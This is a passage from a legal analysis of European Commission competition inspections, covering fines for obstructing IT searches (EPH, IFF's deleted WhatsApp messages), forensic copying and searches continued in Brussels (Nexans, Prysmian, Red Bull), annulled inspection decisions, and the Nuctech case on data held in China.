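The companies argued more persuasively that the Commission has a greater duty to inform people when it blocks an account than when it seals a room, because a blocked account is invisible. Anyone walking past a sealed door can see the seal, but a changed password looks like an ordinary technical fault to the person locked out. The IT employee who took the spokesman's call was doing routine help-desk work. The General Court answered only that the instructions had been unequivocal and that the companies were responsible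 for carrying them out.

That answer is rather brief, but the facts did not help the companies. Nobody can see a block, so someone has to tell the staff about it, and the head of IT was much better placed to do so than the inspectors. He had about 90 minutes to tell seven subordinates, who were all in the same room. The companies claimed that he had not had time, but the court found no evidence for this, and they had not mentioned it in the letter of explanation they sent the Commission four days after the inspection.

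The companies had slightly more reason to complain about the written guidance. Blocking accounts was already standard practice in 2009, according to Citron. But National Law Review's *Seizure of Electronic Data* (2013) reports that the explanatory note did not expressly require IT staff to help block accounts until March 2013, a year after the fine. Gibson Dunn (2013) attributed the change largely to the Commission's experience with EPH. In 2009 the companies probably had only the inspectors' spoken instructions on this. The court considered it enough that the older note mentioned searches of electronic files and that the inspection decision contained the duty to cooperate. In any case, the companies had accepted the minutes, which recorded a specific and clear instruction.

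### Who answers for outside IT staff

The companies also argued that the head of IT worked for an independent company and had no authority to act for them. The General Court rejected this because the executive director had introduced him to the inspectors as the person responsible for IT. The Commission can fine a company for the conduct of anyone generally authorised to act on its behalf. The IT staff were on the bank's payroll but worked for the two companies under their direction.

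If the court had decided otherwise, a company could have avoided responsibility for its email by outsourcing it. Noerr's *E-raids* (2014) therefore advises companies to train external IT providers for inspections as well as their own staff. But the ruling does not make a company liable for everything a provider does. Both findings against EPH rested on the head of IT, whom the inspectors had briefed personally, and the finding on the diversion also rested on the executive director. The court did not have to decide whether a company would be liable if a provider's technician who had never met the inspectors reset a password.

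MLGTS's *Fine of €2,5 Million imposed for negligent access to inbox* (2015) concludes that authorities must assess a company's cooperation "in strictly objective terms". This goes a little too far, because the Commission must still show negligence or intent. But negligence is not hard to show once an inspector has given a clear instruction to the right person. The company must take all necessary measures to ensure that others comply, as in E.ON's case.

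### Why nobody had to prove a deletion

The companies' main technical defence was that no data had been lost. They said that the server automatically kept copies of the spokesman's emails, so he could not have destroyed anything for good. He had also connected remotely, which they said would have prevented him from changing the data on his computer's hard drive. They argued that the diverted messages were on the server too, where the inspectors could have read them at any time. In their view, the Commission should at least have checked when the last backup took place, and it had recovered deleted files in an earlier case.

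The General Court held that none of this mattered, even if true. Inspectors are entitled to find evidence where it would normally be, in this case in the two men's email accounts, and do not have to search the rest of the system for copies of what is missing. The Commission had to prove that someone had access to the blocked account, and did so with the log file. It did not have to prove that this person had manipulated or deleted anything. The court took this rule from its own judgment on E.ON's seal, where the Commission did not have to show that anyone had entered the room.

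The court noted that, according to an annex to the inspection report, the inspectors had tried to restore certain electronic files, but the result was "strange" and many documents were still missing. The court used this only as an additional reason to doubt that everything had been available on the server. It did not find that the spokesman or anyone else had deleted those documents.

The companies also said that the diversion had caught only a few unimportant emails, since the inspection concerned events going back to 2006. The court replied that neither the number nor the importance of the emails mattered. It was enough that the inspection decision covered them, which the companies did not deny. The European Commission's *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers* (2014) says that the Commission needs to review emails exchanged during an inspection as well as older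 ones. This seems reasonable, because people who have just learned of an inspection may well write to each other about the conduct under investigation.

As with the uncatalogued documents in E.ON's sealed room, inspectors usually cannot tell what is missing from a mailbox. They block the account because they have not yet examined or copied it. The General Court noted that a paper file stays under inspectors' physical control for the rest of the visit once they have taken hold of it, whereas someone can hide an electronic file within moments, even while the inspectors are in the room. The inspectors then will not know whether the data they are looking at is complete.

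The Commission does not have to prove deletion. If it did, the companies that deleted evidence most skilfully would be the hardest to punish. The drawback is that a company can be fined even if the account holder only read his email. That may be all EPH's spokesman did, since nobody has shown otherwise.

### How the Commission justified €2.5 million

The fine was about 0.25% of EPH's 2010 turnover of €990.7 million, a quarter of the 1% maximum. EPH and EP Investment Advisors were jointly liable for it. Hall notes that the maximum fine for obstruction was €5,000 before Regulation 1/2003.

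The Commission gave several reasons for the amount:

- the fine had to deter, as with E.ON;
- electronic records are easier to manipulate than paper;
- there were two separate incidents, and the infringement was serious even though one of them was only negligent;
- the failures lasted for much of the inspection, and the risk of tampering grows with every hour that an account stays open or mail is diverted.

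As with E.ON, it had no guidelines for such fines and published no calculation, and the General Court again accepted this.

The companies pointed out that E.ON had paid only 0.14% of its turnover for breaking a seal, which they considered more serious. The General Court saw the two offences as similar. But EPH's case involved two acts, one of them deliberate, and the Commission may also raise its fines over time. In absolute terms, EPH paid about a fifteenth of what E.ON did.

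The companies' other arguments for a lower fine also failed. They said they were small and recently established and did little business across borders. The court replied that none of this could explain why they had ignored a clear instruction, and that the 1% ceiling already took their size into account. The Commission had not gone on to bring a cartel case against them, but this did not help them either, because nobody can know at the start of an investigation whether it will find an infringement.

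The Commission gave the companies some credit for cooperating but did not say how much. The head of IT had signed the minutes, and the companies had acknowledged both incidents in their letter after the inspection. But the head of IT had admitted the incidents only after the inspectors noticed that something was wrong, and the companies had later questioned the value of the minutes he signed. Suez Environnement had handled its broken seal better by cooperating immediately.

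### A block depends on the company's administrators

The IT inspector in Prague took care to give the instruction in person and watch an employee change the passwords. He could therefore confirm that the accounts were blocked at 12:30, but not that they would stay blocked. At least two people in the IT department could reset a password, and the inspectors found out about the second reset only when they next tried to log in.

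The inspectors were also lucky that the employee chose a new password. Many email systems let an administrator give a second person access to a mailbox without changing its password. If he had used that method, the inspectors' password would have kept working, and they might never have noticed the access.

Simple checks would have shortened both failures. If the inspectors had logged in to all four accounts every hour, they would have found the first failure on the same afternoon. For the second, they could have sent a test email to each account and checked whether it arrived.

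The European Commission's current explanatory note is broader than the 2013 version. The older text, which Noerr quotes, mentions blocking "email accounts", while the current note refers to "user accounts" and adds litigation holds to its examples. A litigation hold would have protected the messages in the spokesman's account but not the diverted emails, because a hold on a mailbox cannot preserve mail that never reaches it. To preserve those emails, the inspectors would also have needed some control over the server.

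The company's administrators run the server and switch on any litigation hold, so they can also switch it off. Inspectors could avoid relying on them only by taking over the administrator accounts. The explanatory note provides only for "support" with administrator rights. In Prague, a takeover would also have given the inspectors control of a server that belonged to the companies' former parent.

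## Deleted WhatsApp messages: the IFF case

The inspectors in Prague could ask an IT department to block an email account. A chat on an employee's phone is harder to protect, because the employee can delete it in seconds without help. During an inspection in March 2023, a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), a US maker of scents and flavourings, deleted WhatsApp messages. In June 2024 the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million, the Commission's first fine for deleting messages from a phone app.

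IFF admitted the deletion and accepted the fine, so there is no court judgment to compare with those on E.ON and EPH. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024) describes the facts and the fine in two pages.

### A phone with messages missing

The Commission suspected collusion among makers of consumer fragrances, which are used in products such as detergents. On 10 February 2023, it adopted an inspection decision addressed to IFF's US parent company and every company the parent controlled, and it searched the French subsidiary's premises from 7 to 10 March. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the investigation also targeted the Swiss companies Givaudan and Firmenich and the German company Symrise.

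The inspectors asked to review the phones of several IFF employees. One of them, a senior employee, had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning that he was a target of the inspection. IFF handed over his phone without mentioning the deletion. The summary does not say whether anyone else at IFF knew about it by then.

The inspection team's forensic experts examined the phone on the spot and found evidence that messages had been deleted after the notification. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* credits "cutting-edge" forensic tools but does not describe the traces they found. The timing mattered because the duty to preserve data begins with the notification. Deleting the same messages a week earlier would probably not have counted as obstruction.

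The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2024) says that inspectors restored "most or possibly all" of the relevant messages, with IFF's help, through a backup system. The hearing officer checks that companies' procedural rights are respected. Inspectors can count the messages they recovered but may not know how many there were originally, which could explain the word "possibly".

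Deleting a chat is a fairly unreliable way to hide it, because the other person normally keeps a copy. The Commission was also inspecting other fragrance makers that month, but it has not said whether it found the deleted messages on a competitor's phone.

### Why recovering the messages did not excuse IFF

The Commission classified the deletion as producing the required business records "in incomplete form", whereas it had classified EPH's conduct as a refusal to submit to an inspection. On this reading, IFF committed the infringement when it handed over the phone with messages missing. The Commission states that restoring the data later cannot undo the infringement.

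This rule makes practical sense because, if recovering deleted messages excused a company, its employees could delete them without putting the company at risk. Either the inspectors would recover the messages and there would be no fine, or they would fail and might never learn what was missing.

Recovering the deleted messages helped the Commission prove its case. In the E.ON and EPH cases, nobody could say whether any evidence had disappeared. In the IFF case, the Commission could read the messages and found that they concerned the subject of the investigation. It counted this against IFF when setting the fine, but reduced the fine because IFF had helped to recover the messages.

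If the messages had been unrecoverable, the Commission might have found it harder to show that they were business records. It could perhaps have alleged a refusal to submit to the inspection instead, as it did with EPH, but it did not have to address this in the IFF decision.

### How the Commission arrived at €15.9 million

IFF's turnover in 2023 was €10.615 billion, so the 1% ceiling would have allowed a fine of about €106 million. The Commission considered 0.30% of turnover appropriate, or about €31.8 million, and then halved it to 0.15%, which came to €15.9 million after rounding.

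Several factors made the infringement "very serious" in the Commission's view:

- producing incomplete records is very serious by nature, because inspectors must be able to examine all the data they ask for;
- the employee deleted the messages intentionally;
- he was a senior employee and a target of the investigation;
- the messages were relevant to the investigation;
- nobody told the inspectors, who had to discover the deletion themselves.

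As in E.ON and EPH, the Commission wanted the fine to deter. It did not increase the fine for duration because it regarded the deletion as instantaneous.

The IFF decision is more transparent than the E.ON and EPH decisions because it gives a starting percentage and the size of the reduction. But it does not explain why these factors warrant 0.30% rather than, say, 0.20% or 0.50%.

### What IFF did to have the fine halved

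IFF earned the reduction in three ways. It admitted the deletion as soon as the inspectors detected it, and they recorded this in the inspection minutes. It helped restore the messages the same day. A year later, it agreed to a cooperation procedure, which the Commission had never used before for obstruction.

The Commission modelled this procedure on its settlements with cartel members. It opened formal proceedings on 12 March 2024 and then discussed the charges and the likely range of fines with IFF. At the end of April, IFF sent a submission in which it acknowledged liability, named the highest fine it would accept, and confirmed that it had seen enough of the evidence. It also gave up its rights to further access to the file and to an oral hearing, unless the formal charges differed from its submission. The Commission sent charges that matched the submission on 16 May and adopted its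 decision on 24 June.

The law firm Steptoe points out that IFF's 50% reduction is far more than the 10% a company gets for settling a cartel case. The comparison is a little unfair, because it also rewarded IFF's help during the inspection, and companies that help prove a cartel can earn a separate reduction under the Commission's leniency programme. The Commission did not say how much of the 50% it gave for each of the three kinds of cooperation.

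The procedure probably saved more work than time. Steptoe also credits it with a very quick result, and the formal proceedings did take less than four months, but the Commission had waited a year to open them. The case took more than 15 months from the inspection, whereas the Commission fined Suez Environnement in 13 months without any such procedure.

A company has no right to this procedure, and the Commission decides case by case whether to offer it. The reduction is not fixed at 50% either. In September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield, a company in the synthetic turf industry, for incomplete answers to a written request for information. It cut that fine by 30%, to around €172,000, to reward cooperation that began after the company learned it was under investigation for the breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing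 incomplete information*. IFF had admitted its breach on the spot, which may partly explain the difference.

Eurofield's fine also started at 0.3% of turnover, according to the law firm Core Attorneys, although the Commission found only that the company had been "at least negligent", whereas IFF's employee had acted intentionally. Advocate General Bot had argued in E.ON's case that the Commission should take negligence into account when setting a fine, but there is little sign that it did so here.

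### Why IFF paid for one employee's decision

IFF (2024) said that the employee, who has since left, deleted the messages against "explicit instructions" from both its legal department and the Commission. If so, IFF had given the kind of warning that E.ON and EPH's head of IT failed to give. The Commission still fined IFF for an intentional infringement rather than a negligent one.

In the summary, the Commission reasons that IFF had to produce complete records but failed to because the person holding the phone had deliberately deleted some of them. The Commission thus treated his intention as the company's. This fits the rule from EPH's case that a company is responsible for the actions of anyone generally authorised to act on its behalf. He worked for both the French subsidiary and the US parent, and the Commission fined both.

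After the E.ON case, Fieldfisher asked whether a company would be liable if an employee broke a seal against clear instructions. The Commission now seems to think it would, at least for deleted messages. The EU courts have not confirmed this, because IFF accepted liability instead of contesting it. The published summary does not mention the legal department's warning, even as a reason for a lower fine.

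A warning to staff should not be a complete defence, even if IFF could hardly have done more to control what an employee did on his phone. Giving a warning takes little effort, and the company would still benefit from any evidence its staff destroyed. *EU WhatsApp Deletion Fine Sends Clear Message* (Hall, 2024) calls a large fine "inevitable" for any company responsible for obstruction. That is too strong, since the regulation allows the Commission to impose one but does not require it, but a company clearly cannot count on blaming a disobedient employee.

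To meet its duty to preserve data, the company must tell its staff about the inspection, but this also alerts anyone who wants to delete something. The safest course is to collect the phones of the people concerned at the moment they are told. Under the European Commission's explanatory note, inspectors may keep devices they have selected under their control until the end of the visit, though they may return them earlier, for instance once they have made a forensic copy.

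Collecting a phone may not preserve its WhatsApp messages if the owner has set them to delete automatically after a certain time. The explanatory note does not mention this function, but a company that leaves the timer running after being notified of the inspection risks a fine for negligence.

### Private phones used for work

Steptoe describes the devices the inspectors reviewed as personal, but according to the Commission's summary, the messages were on a "professional" phone. The IFF case therefore did not test the Commission's more controversial claim that it may also search employees' own phones.

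The Commission added this claim to its explanatory note in September 2015, according to Mondaq's *Commission revises its explanatory note on inspection powers*. The Commission relies on its power to examine business records on any medium, so the claim applies to phones used for work, regardless of who bought them. The Commission's answers on the IFF case omit the note's condition that inspectors must find the device on the premises.

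A month after the change, the competition lawyer Kinsella argued in *Call My Bluff* (2015) that the Commission was claiming a power it did not have. He imagined an inspector demanding an iPhone that an employee had bought under a contract in his own name. The phone belongs to the employee, even if the employer reimburses some of the cost. The employee is not an undertaking, so the competition rules and the procedures for enforcing them do not bind him. In Kinsella's view, data protection law also prevents the company from ordering him to hand over the phone, which is full of family photos. The Commission might then accuse the company of withholding something it does not control.

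In its explanatory note, the Commission responds mainly by explaining how it handles the data. It says that individuals' personal data are not the target of an inspection, and that it may use them only to enforce the competition rules, in line with the data protection regulation for EU institutions. Inspectors will also try to review sensitive files separately if the company identifies them.

These safeguards meet part of the privacy objection, but they leave open what the company should do if the employee leaves with the phone. The Commission can fine only the company, and whether a fine would be lawful might depend on how much control the company had. Kinsella thought the Commission might be counting on company policies that reserve a right to inspect employees' devices. A company with such a policy would find it harder to claim that it was powerless.

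The General Court rejected a related complaint by the French retail group Les Mousquetaires as inadmissible, according to a court press release published by Loyens & Loeff. The Commission had copied the contents of laptops and mobile phones at the inspected companies, according to the law firm Luther, and the group objected to the copying of data about its employees' and managers' private lives. A company can ask the Commission not to take private data, or to return them, but the request must be "clear and precise", the Kluwer Competition Law Blog explains. Without such a request, there is no decision that the company can challenge in court.

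The employee's privacy therefore depends largely on the employer speaking up in time, but their interests may differ. A company hoping for a reduced fine may not want to argue with the inspectors about an employee's private messages.

### The cartel fines and later obstruction cases

The Commission finished its investigation of the fragrance makers on 25 November 2026. It fined Givaudan, Firmenich and IFF a total of €471.9 million for exchanging sensitive information, including planned price increases and negotiating tactics towards their customer Unilever. The infringement lasted from March 2019 until the inspections in March 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €471.9m fine on largest fragrance firms for cartel* (2026). Symrise was not fined.

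IFF's share of the fines was €81.9 million, about five times its fine for the deletion. Salvador (2026) reports in *EU fines fragrance suppliers €471.9 million over exchanges of pricing information* that all three companies received reductions under the leniency programme and a further 10% for settling. IFF therefore did not lose its leniency because of the deletion.

The Commission does not appear to have opened another case over deleted data in 2025 or 2026. The closest is its case against the owner of the online marketplace Temu under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers subsidies from non-EU governments. On 31 July 2026 it sent the company formal objections about an inspection in Dublin in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection* alleges that the company failed to provide specific business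 records and basic information about its organisation and IT systems, but does not allege that anyone deleted data.

Temu can still reply to these preliminary findings. The fine could be up to 1% of turnover, as in competition cases. Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement* (2026) notes that under this regulation the Commission can also decide the subsidy case on the facts it has, which may leave an uncooperative company worse off than if it had provided the information.

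## Copying company data and finishing the search in Brussels: Nexans, Prysmian and Red Bull

Blocking an account or collecting a phone stops the company from changing evidence before the inspectors have copied it. Inspectors often copy a whole drive before they know what is on it, so they take much more than they are entitled to keep. After an inspection in January 2009, the cable makers Nexans and Prysmian objected to this and to the Commission taking the copies to Brussels to search them. The Court of Justice did not rule on these objections until 2020.

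### From the laptop to the case file

Once inspectors have chosen whose data they want, they can carry a laptop to their room, but they have to copy server data over the company's network. The European Commission told the OECD that download speed can be a practical problem. The Commission expects the company to put the inspectors' requests first and give them the best capacity it has. The company may also no longer own a machine that can read its old backups.

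The Commission's technicians then make the forensic copy of all or part of the data on a device. For a computer, they may make a copy-image, which reproduces the whole hard drive as it is at that moment, including files that the user seems to have deleted. Such files often survive because deleting a file normally just marks its space on the drive as free.

Next, software indexes the copy by cataloguing every word on it. Indexing generally takes a considerable time, according to the General Court's *Prysmian and Prysmian cavi e sistemi v Commission* (2018), and the larger the drive, the longer it takes. The Commission copies the data before reading it mainly because the company could not use its computer while the software indexed the original. The time needed would be a much bigger obstacle at an AI data center than at a cable maker.

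The inspectors then run their keywords, open the hits and make a provisional selection for the company to review. The company signs the export list only after this review, so the list records the final set of documents the Commission has taken.

In 2009 the inspectors printed the documents they wanted, but since 2013 they have taken them in their original electronic format. Officials may later split an item into its parts, so that an email and each of its attachments get separate reference numbers in the case file. Other companies accused in the same case may be allowed to see that file, but the Commission first asks the inspected company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a version with the secrets removed.

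The last step is to wipe the Commission's equipment. Ordinary deletion would not be enough, since the Commission itself has recovered deleted files.

### Two inspections in January 2009

In October 2008 the Swedish company ABB told the Commission about a cartel among makers of high-voltage power cables and asked for immunity from fines. On 28 January 2009 inspectors arrived at Nexans in France and Prysmian in Milan.

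On the third day at Nexans, the inspectors discovered that someone had deleted the contents of an employee's hard drive since the inspection began, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*. They recovered some of the files. At the end of the visit, they made a copy-image of the drive and copied some other documents. They took two copies to Brussels in a sealed envelope and gave a third to Nexans' lawyers. A month later, they opened the envelope in the lawyers' presence. Stibbe's *Home, but not alone* (2020) reports that the review took eight working days.

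Nexans does not seem to have paid anything extra for the deletion. The Commission first fined a company for obstructing an IT search in 2012, and that company was EPH. When it fined the cable cartel in 2014, it found an aggravating circumstance only for ABB. Fifteen years after the inspection at Nexans, IFF paid €15.9 million for a similar deletion.

At Prysmian, the inspectors examined the computers of five employees. On the second day they announced that they would need more than the planned three days. Prysmian offered to let them in over the weekend, or to have its premises sealed so that they could resume the following week. On the third day the inspectors instead decided to make copy-images of three of the five hard drives and examine the copies in Brussels.

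Prysmian protested that this was illegal. The inspectors replied that they would treat any objection as "non-cooperation". Prysmian gave in, but first drafted a statement reserving its right to challenge the procedure, which the inspectors signed. This was a sensible way to avoid a fine.

The inspectors opened the envelopes on 26 February with Prysmian's lawyers present and finished on 2 March, with a weekend in between. They printed the relevant documents and gave the lawyers a second set and a list of the documents. Each evening they sealed the office where they were working, and the lawyers watched them seal and reopen it. At the end they wiped the copy-images in front of Prysmian's representatives.

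Unlike the seal on E.ON's door, which guarded against interference by the company, the sealed envelope and office in Brussels let the company check that the Commission had not read its data while the lawyers were away.

### Whether the search could leave the company's premises

Both companies went to court immediately, but in 2012 the General Court refused to examine how the inspectors had copied the data, because the Commission had not yet made a final decision. The court said the companies could have refused to let the inspectors take the copies and then challenged the resulting fine. They would have had a ruling sooner, but risked having to pay the fine.

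In its final decision in April 2014, the Commission fined Nexans €70.6 million. It held Prysmian's cable subsidiary liable for €104.6 million, part jointly with its former owner Pirelli and part jointly with Prysmian and the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The companies could then renew their complaints about the inspection, and the General Court ruled on them in July 2018.

Prysmian first argued that Regulation 1/2003 allows inspectors to copy business records, but not to copy an entire drive without checking whether its contents are relevant. The General Court found nothing in the regulation that limits copying to records the inspectors have already reviewed. Inspectors copy the drive to index it and find the relevant documents, which makes the copying part of the search. The inspectors had added to the case file only the documents they selected in Brussels, not the whole drive.

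At the hearing, Prysmian no longer disputed the copy-images themselves. It objected only to the inspectors taking them away, and argued that the law allowed a search only at the company's premises. The General Court replied that the regulation does not require inspectors to search only there when they cannot finish in the time they had planned, as long as the company gets the same guarantees in Brussels as it would have had at its own premises.

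Prysmian also relied on the inspection decision, which stated that the inspection "can take place at any premises" of the group. The court read "can" as leaving room for other places, including Brussels. This reading is rather strained, since people would normally take the sentence as a list of where the inspectors may search. The decision gave a start date but no end date, and the court accepted that too, although the Commission must finish within a reasonable time. Prysmian had not argued that a month's wait was unreasonable.

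Prysmian also complained that the delay had hurt its chances under the leniency programme, which rewards companies for evidence that adds significantly to what the Commission already has. Prysmian said that it could not judge what would be new to the Commission while its drives were in Brussels. The court pointed out that Prysmian still had the originals, and that having a copy is different from knowing what is on it. The inspectors had not examined the contents before they opened the envelopes, so until then Prysmian could still have told them about valuable documents on the drives.

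The Court of Justice dismissed Nexans's appeal on 16 July 2020. That September, it also rejected Prysmian's appeal, which raised the same issue, according to *CJEU Case C-601/18 / Judgment* (2020), an entry in the case-law database of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA).

Nexans argued that the Commission's investigative powers should be interpreted narrowly. As Vanhanen explains in *European Commission's Investigative Powers In Dawn Raids Clarified* (2020), the Court of Justice agreed that the law strictly limits these powers but rejected the argument that they must be interpreted narrowly. An inspection has to begin at the company's premises but does not always have to end there. Moving it can benefit the company, because the inspectors leave its offices sooner. Stibbe notes that the legislation does not expressly mention a right to continue in Brussels. The court inferred this right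 from the Commission's other powers.

The court attached conditions to this right:

- the Commission must have a reason for the move, either to make the inspection more effective or to avoid disrupting the company's business too much;
- continuing in Brussels must not intrude on the company's rights more than continuing on site would;
- the Commission must reimburse additional costs that result solely from the continuation, if the company makes a reasoned request.

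The Commission should easily find a reason to continue a search in Brussels, because a large amount of data will usually provide one. Prysmian's offer to keep its offices open did not oblige the inspectors to stay. The duty to treat the company as well in Brussels as on site is more useful, because a company can compare the two procedures. But neither condition limits how long the search can last. Inspectors staying in a hotel near the company's offices have some incentive to finish, and they lose most of it once the search moves to the Commission's own building. Stibbe predicted in 2020 that inspections could become longer and more exhaustive.

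Under its explanatory note, the Commission may return the sealed envelope unopened instead of taking the data to Brussels, or ask the company to keep the envelope in a safe place until the inspectors come back on an announced visit. If the company keeps it, the Commission has to rely on a seal controlled by the company under suspicion, as it did with E.ON.

### Red Bull's legal fees

In March 2023 the Commission spent five days inspecting the offices of the energy drink maker Red Bull in Austria, Paris and Amsterdam. At the closing meeting, the inspectors announced that they would continue the inspection in Brussels, using the documents they had copied and further data that Red Bull had yet to supply, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-726/26 P, Red Bull v Commission*. At Nexans and Prysmian, inspectors had taken away only data copied on site.

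The Brussels phase of the Red Bull inspection ran from 14 to 20 June and from 29 August to 29 September. It took up to 29 working days, compared with eight for Nexans and three for Prysmian. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but Red Bull's case fits Stibbe's prediction.

Red Bull sent its employees and its usual Austrian lawyers to Brussels and hired a second law firm there. It asked the Commission to reimburse everyone's travel, accommodation and daily expenses, and all the fees of both firms. In October 2024 the Commission agreed to pay everything except the fees. Red Bull sued for the fees, which came to about €300,000 according to *Red Bull denied bid for compensation for legal fees* (Boyce, 2026). If the search took all 29 days, that is roughly €10,000 a day.

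The General Court dismissed the action on 22 April 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Antitrust investigations* (2026), explains that a cost is "additional" only if the move to Brussels is its only cause and the company would not have had it during the same inspection at its own premises. Hotel bills meet this test, but lawyers' fees generally do not, because Red Bull had used lawyers throughout the on-site visit and would probably have kept them if the inspectors had stayed.

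Red Bull has appealed. EU Law Radar sums up the result so far as "the hotels, not the lawyers" and sees some merit in the complaint that the General Court turned a question of fact into a fixed rule about a type of cost. But Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* reports that, under the ruling, a company can in principle recover certain fees if it shows that its lawyers would not have provided those services on site. The Brussels firm's fees seem the most likely to qualify, since Red Bull had hired it specifically for this phase, but the court replied that nobody had required Red Bull to hire a second firm. Red Bull had also never supplied the detailed breakdown of fees that the Commission requested, because it insisted on full reimbursement.

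The weakest part of the judgment is its assumption that, without the move to Brussels, the inspectors would have continued the same search at Red Bull's offices. On-site inspections seldom last a full week, and it is hard to imagine inspectors occupying offices in three countries for another 29 working days. They might well have searched less data instead, and Red Bull would then have paid its lawyers for fewer days. Red Bull argues on appeal, among other grounds, that the General Court did not properly define this hypothetical alternative.

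For now, the company pays most of the cost of a long search. The Commission decides how long the search lasts and pays for travel and hotels, while the company pays its lawyers for each day. Red Bull can afford this, but a small company might have to leave the inspectors unobserved for part of the search.

A company also struggles to get a court to consider whether a search took too long. According to the law firm Luther, the General Court declined to examine how the Commission had carried out the search when it upheld the decision to inspect Red Bull in October 2025. In the costs case, it held that Red Bull's complaint that the search was disproportionately long was aimed at the wrong decision, because the case concerned only reimbursement. Red Bull's second ground of appeal asks the Court of Justice to link reimbursement to the length of the search. If it succeeds, the Commission might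 have to pay more when it keeps a company in Brussels for longer than necessary.

### What the inspectors may not keep or read

Copying an entire drive also copies any letters from the company's lawyers stored on it. Nexans argued that this endangered legal privilege. According to Vanhanen, the Court of Justice considered companies sufficiently protected as long as the Commission strictly respects their rights of defence when it later assesses the data. In practice, this protection depends on lawyers watching the review, so it matters more who pays them in Brussels.

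During a Commission investigation of the ethanol market, the company Alcogroup chose not to have anyone watch the digital review. It later challenged the inspection over its privileged documents, and also challenged the Commission's refusal to suspend the investigation. The General Court rejected the case as inadmissible, and the Court of Justice of the European Union left that ruling in place in *Alcogroup and Alcodis v European Commission* (2019). A company therefore has to protect its privileged documents during the search itself.

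In July 2026, the Court of Justice set a stricter limit for phones and laptops that belong to individuals, in a case about inspections by the Portuguese competition authority. Freshfields' *Beyond or within reach* (2026) reports that national authorities may seize emails on a company's systems without prior court approval if a court can fully review the inspection afterwards. But they need approval from a court or an independent administrative body before they look at data on a device owned by an employee or manager. They can still take the device if they keep it sealed until they have that approval.

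The ruling does not formally apply to the Commission, which inspects under a different law. But the court based it on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds the Commission. There seems to be little reason to give an employee's own phone less protection from Commission inspectors than from Portuguese ones. The Commission's claim that it may examine private phones used for work now looks weaker than when Kinsella criticised it in 2015. The court did not decide whether company phones that employees also use privately need the same protection.

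The inspectors must also stay within the subject of the inspection decision. In the cable cases, the decisions covered all electric cables, but the General Court found in 2012 that the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect only the makers of high-voltage underwater and underground ones. The court relied partly on the Commission's press release about the raids, which mentioned only high-voltage underwater cables, and on the inspectors' focus on employees who worked with them. It annulled the parts of both decisions that covered other cables. The Commission said this made no difference to its file.

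### When a court annuls the inspection decision

The Commission lost much more in a case about French supermarkets. In February 2017 it ordered inspections at several retail groups, including Casino and Les Mousquetaires, because it suspected them of exchanging information. The inspectors copied the contents of computers. Before the raids, Commission officials had interviewed some of the retailers' suppliers but had only written internal notes instead of properly recording the conversations.

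The General Court accepted the lack of proper interview records because the Commission had not yet formally opened an investigation. The Court of Justice disagreed, according to *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). It held that the Commission must record every interview meant to collect information about the subject of an investigation, including those held before the formal opening. An audio recording would have been enough. Without the interviews, the Commission lacked enough evidence to justify the raids, so the court annulled the inspection decisions in full in March 2023.

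By then the Commission had spent six years on the case. Mayer Brown, which represented one of the companies, reports in *The Fundamental Importance Of Gathering Sufficient Evidence* (2025) that the Commission closed the investigation. The retailers won because of how the Commission had gathered its evidence before the raids, not because the inspectors had copied too much. White & Case's *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions* notes that the court rejected their argument that the law gives companies too few ways to challenge an inspector's conduct.

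The tyre maker Michelin won a smaller victory in July 2025. The Commission had inspected it in January 2024 because it suspected tyre makers of signalling future prices to one another in earnings calls, the public calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. The Commission had screened "hundreds of thousands" of such calls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*.

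The General Court upheld the decision for the more recent years but annulled it for the period before 16 January 2019. Freshfields explains that the Commission had no evidence from that earlier period and had relied on later calls that referred back to it. As a result, the Commission cannot use anything it seized that relates to the earlier period, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). Michelin said it did not intend to appeal.

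A forensic copy can therefore be partly usable. For most emails, officials can check the date. It is less clear what they should do with an email from 2020 that describes a conversation about prices in 2018. In the supermarkets case they had nothing to sort, because no part of the inspection decision survived.

The Commission can meet the standard without an informer such as ABB. In April 2025 the General Court upheld the decision to inspect Symrise in the fragrance investigation, which the Commission had based largely on companies' answers to requests for information and a report compiled from public sources. The Commission did not go on to fine Symrise, but this does not make the inspection unlawful, because the court judges it on the evidence the Commission had beforehand. The court also upheld the decision to inspect Red Bull.

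Even a company that wins its challenge usually wins after the inspectors have read the data. Michelin waited about 18 months for its judgment. The Commission can remove documents from its file, but its officials will still know what was in them. After the 2012 judgments on cables, Wolters Kluwer thought it debatable whether the Commission could use such knowledge to open a new investigation. It also suggested that the Commission might formally request new copies of the same documents, which the company would still have.

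## Data held on servers outside the EU: the Nuctech case

In April 2024, Commission inspectors visited two European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes held on servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing Chinese law. The EU courts have twice declined to suspend the Commission's demands but have not yet decided whether they are lawful. The Chinese government has forbidden anyone to help the Commission enforce them.

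### Why a subsidy case matters for competition inspections

The Commission was acting under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which it also used against Temu. It suspects that grants, tax breaks and cheap loans from the Chinese state helped Nuctech underbid its rivals for contracts to supply scanners to airports, ports and border posts.

The case is relevant to competition inspections because the Commission's powers are nearly the same under both regulations. The judge in the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) called their inspection provisions "equivalent". The ceilings for obstruction fines and daily penalties also match those in competition law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*.

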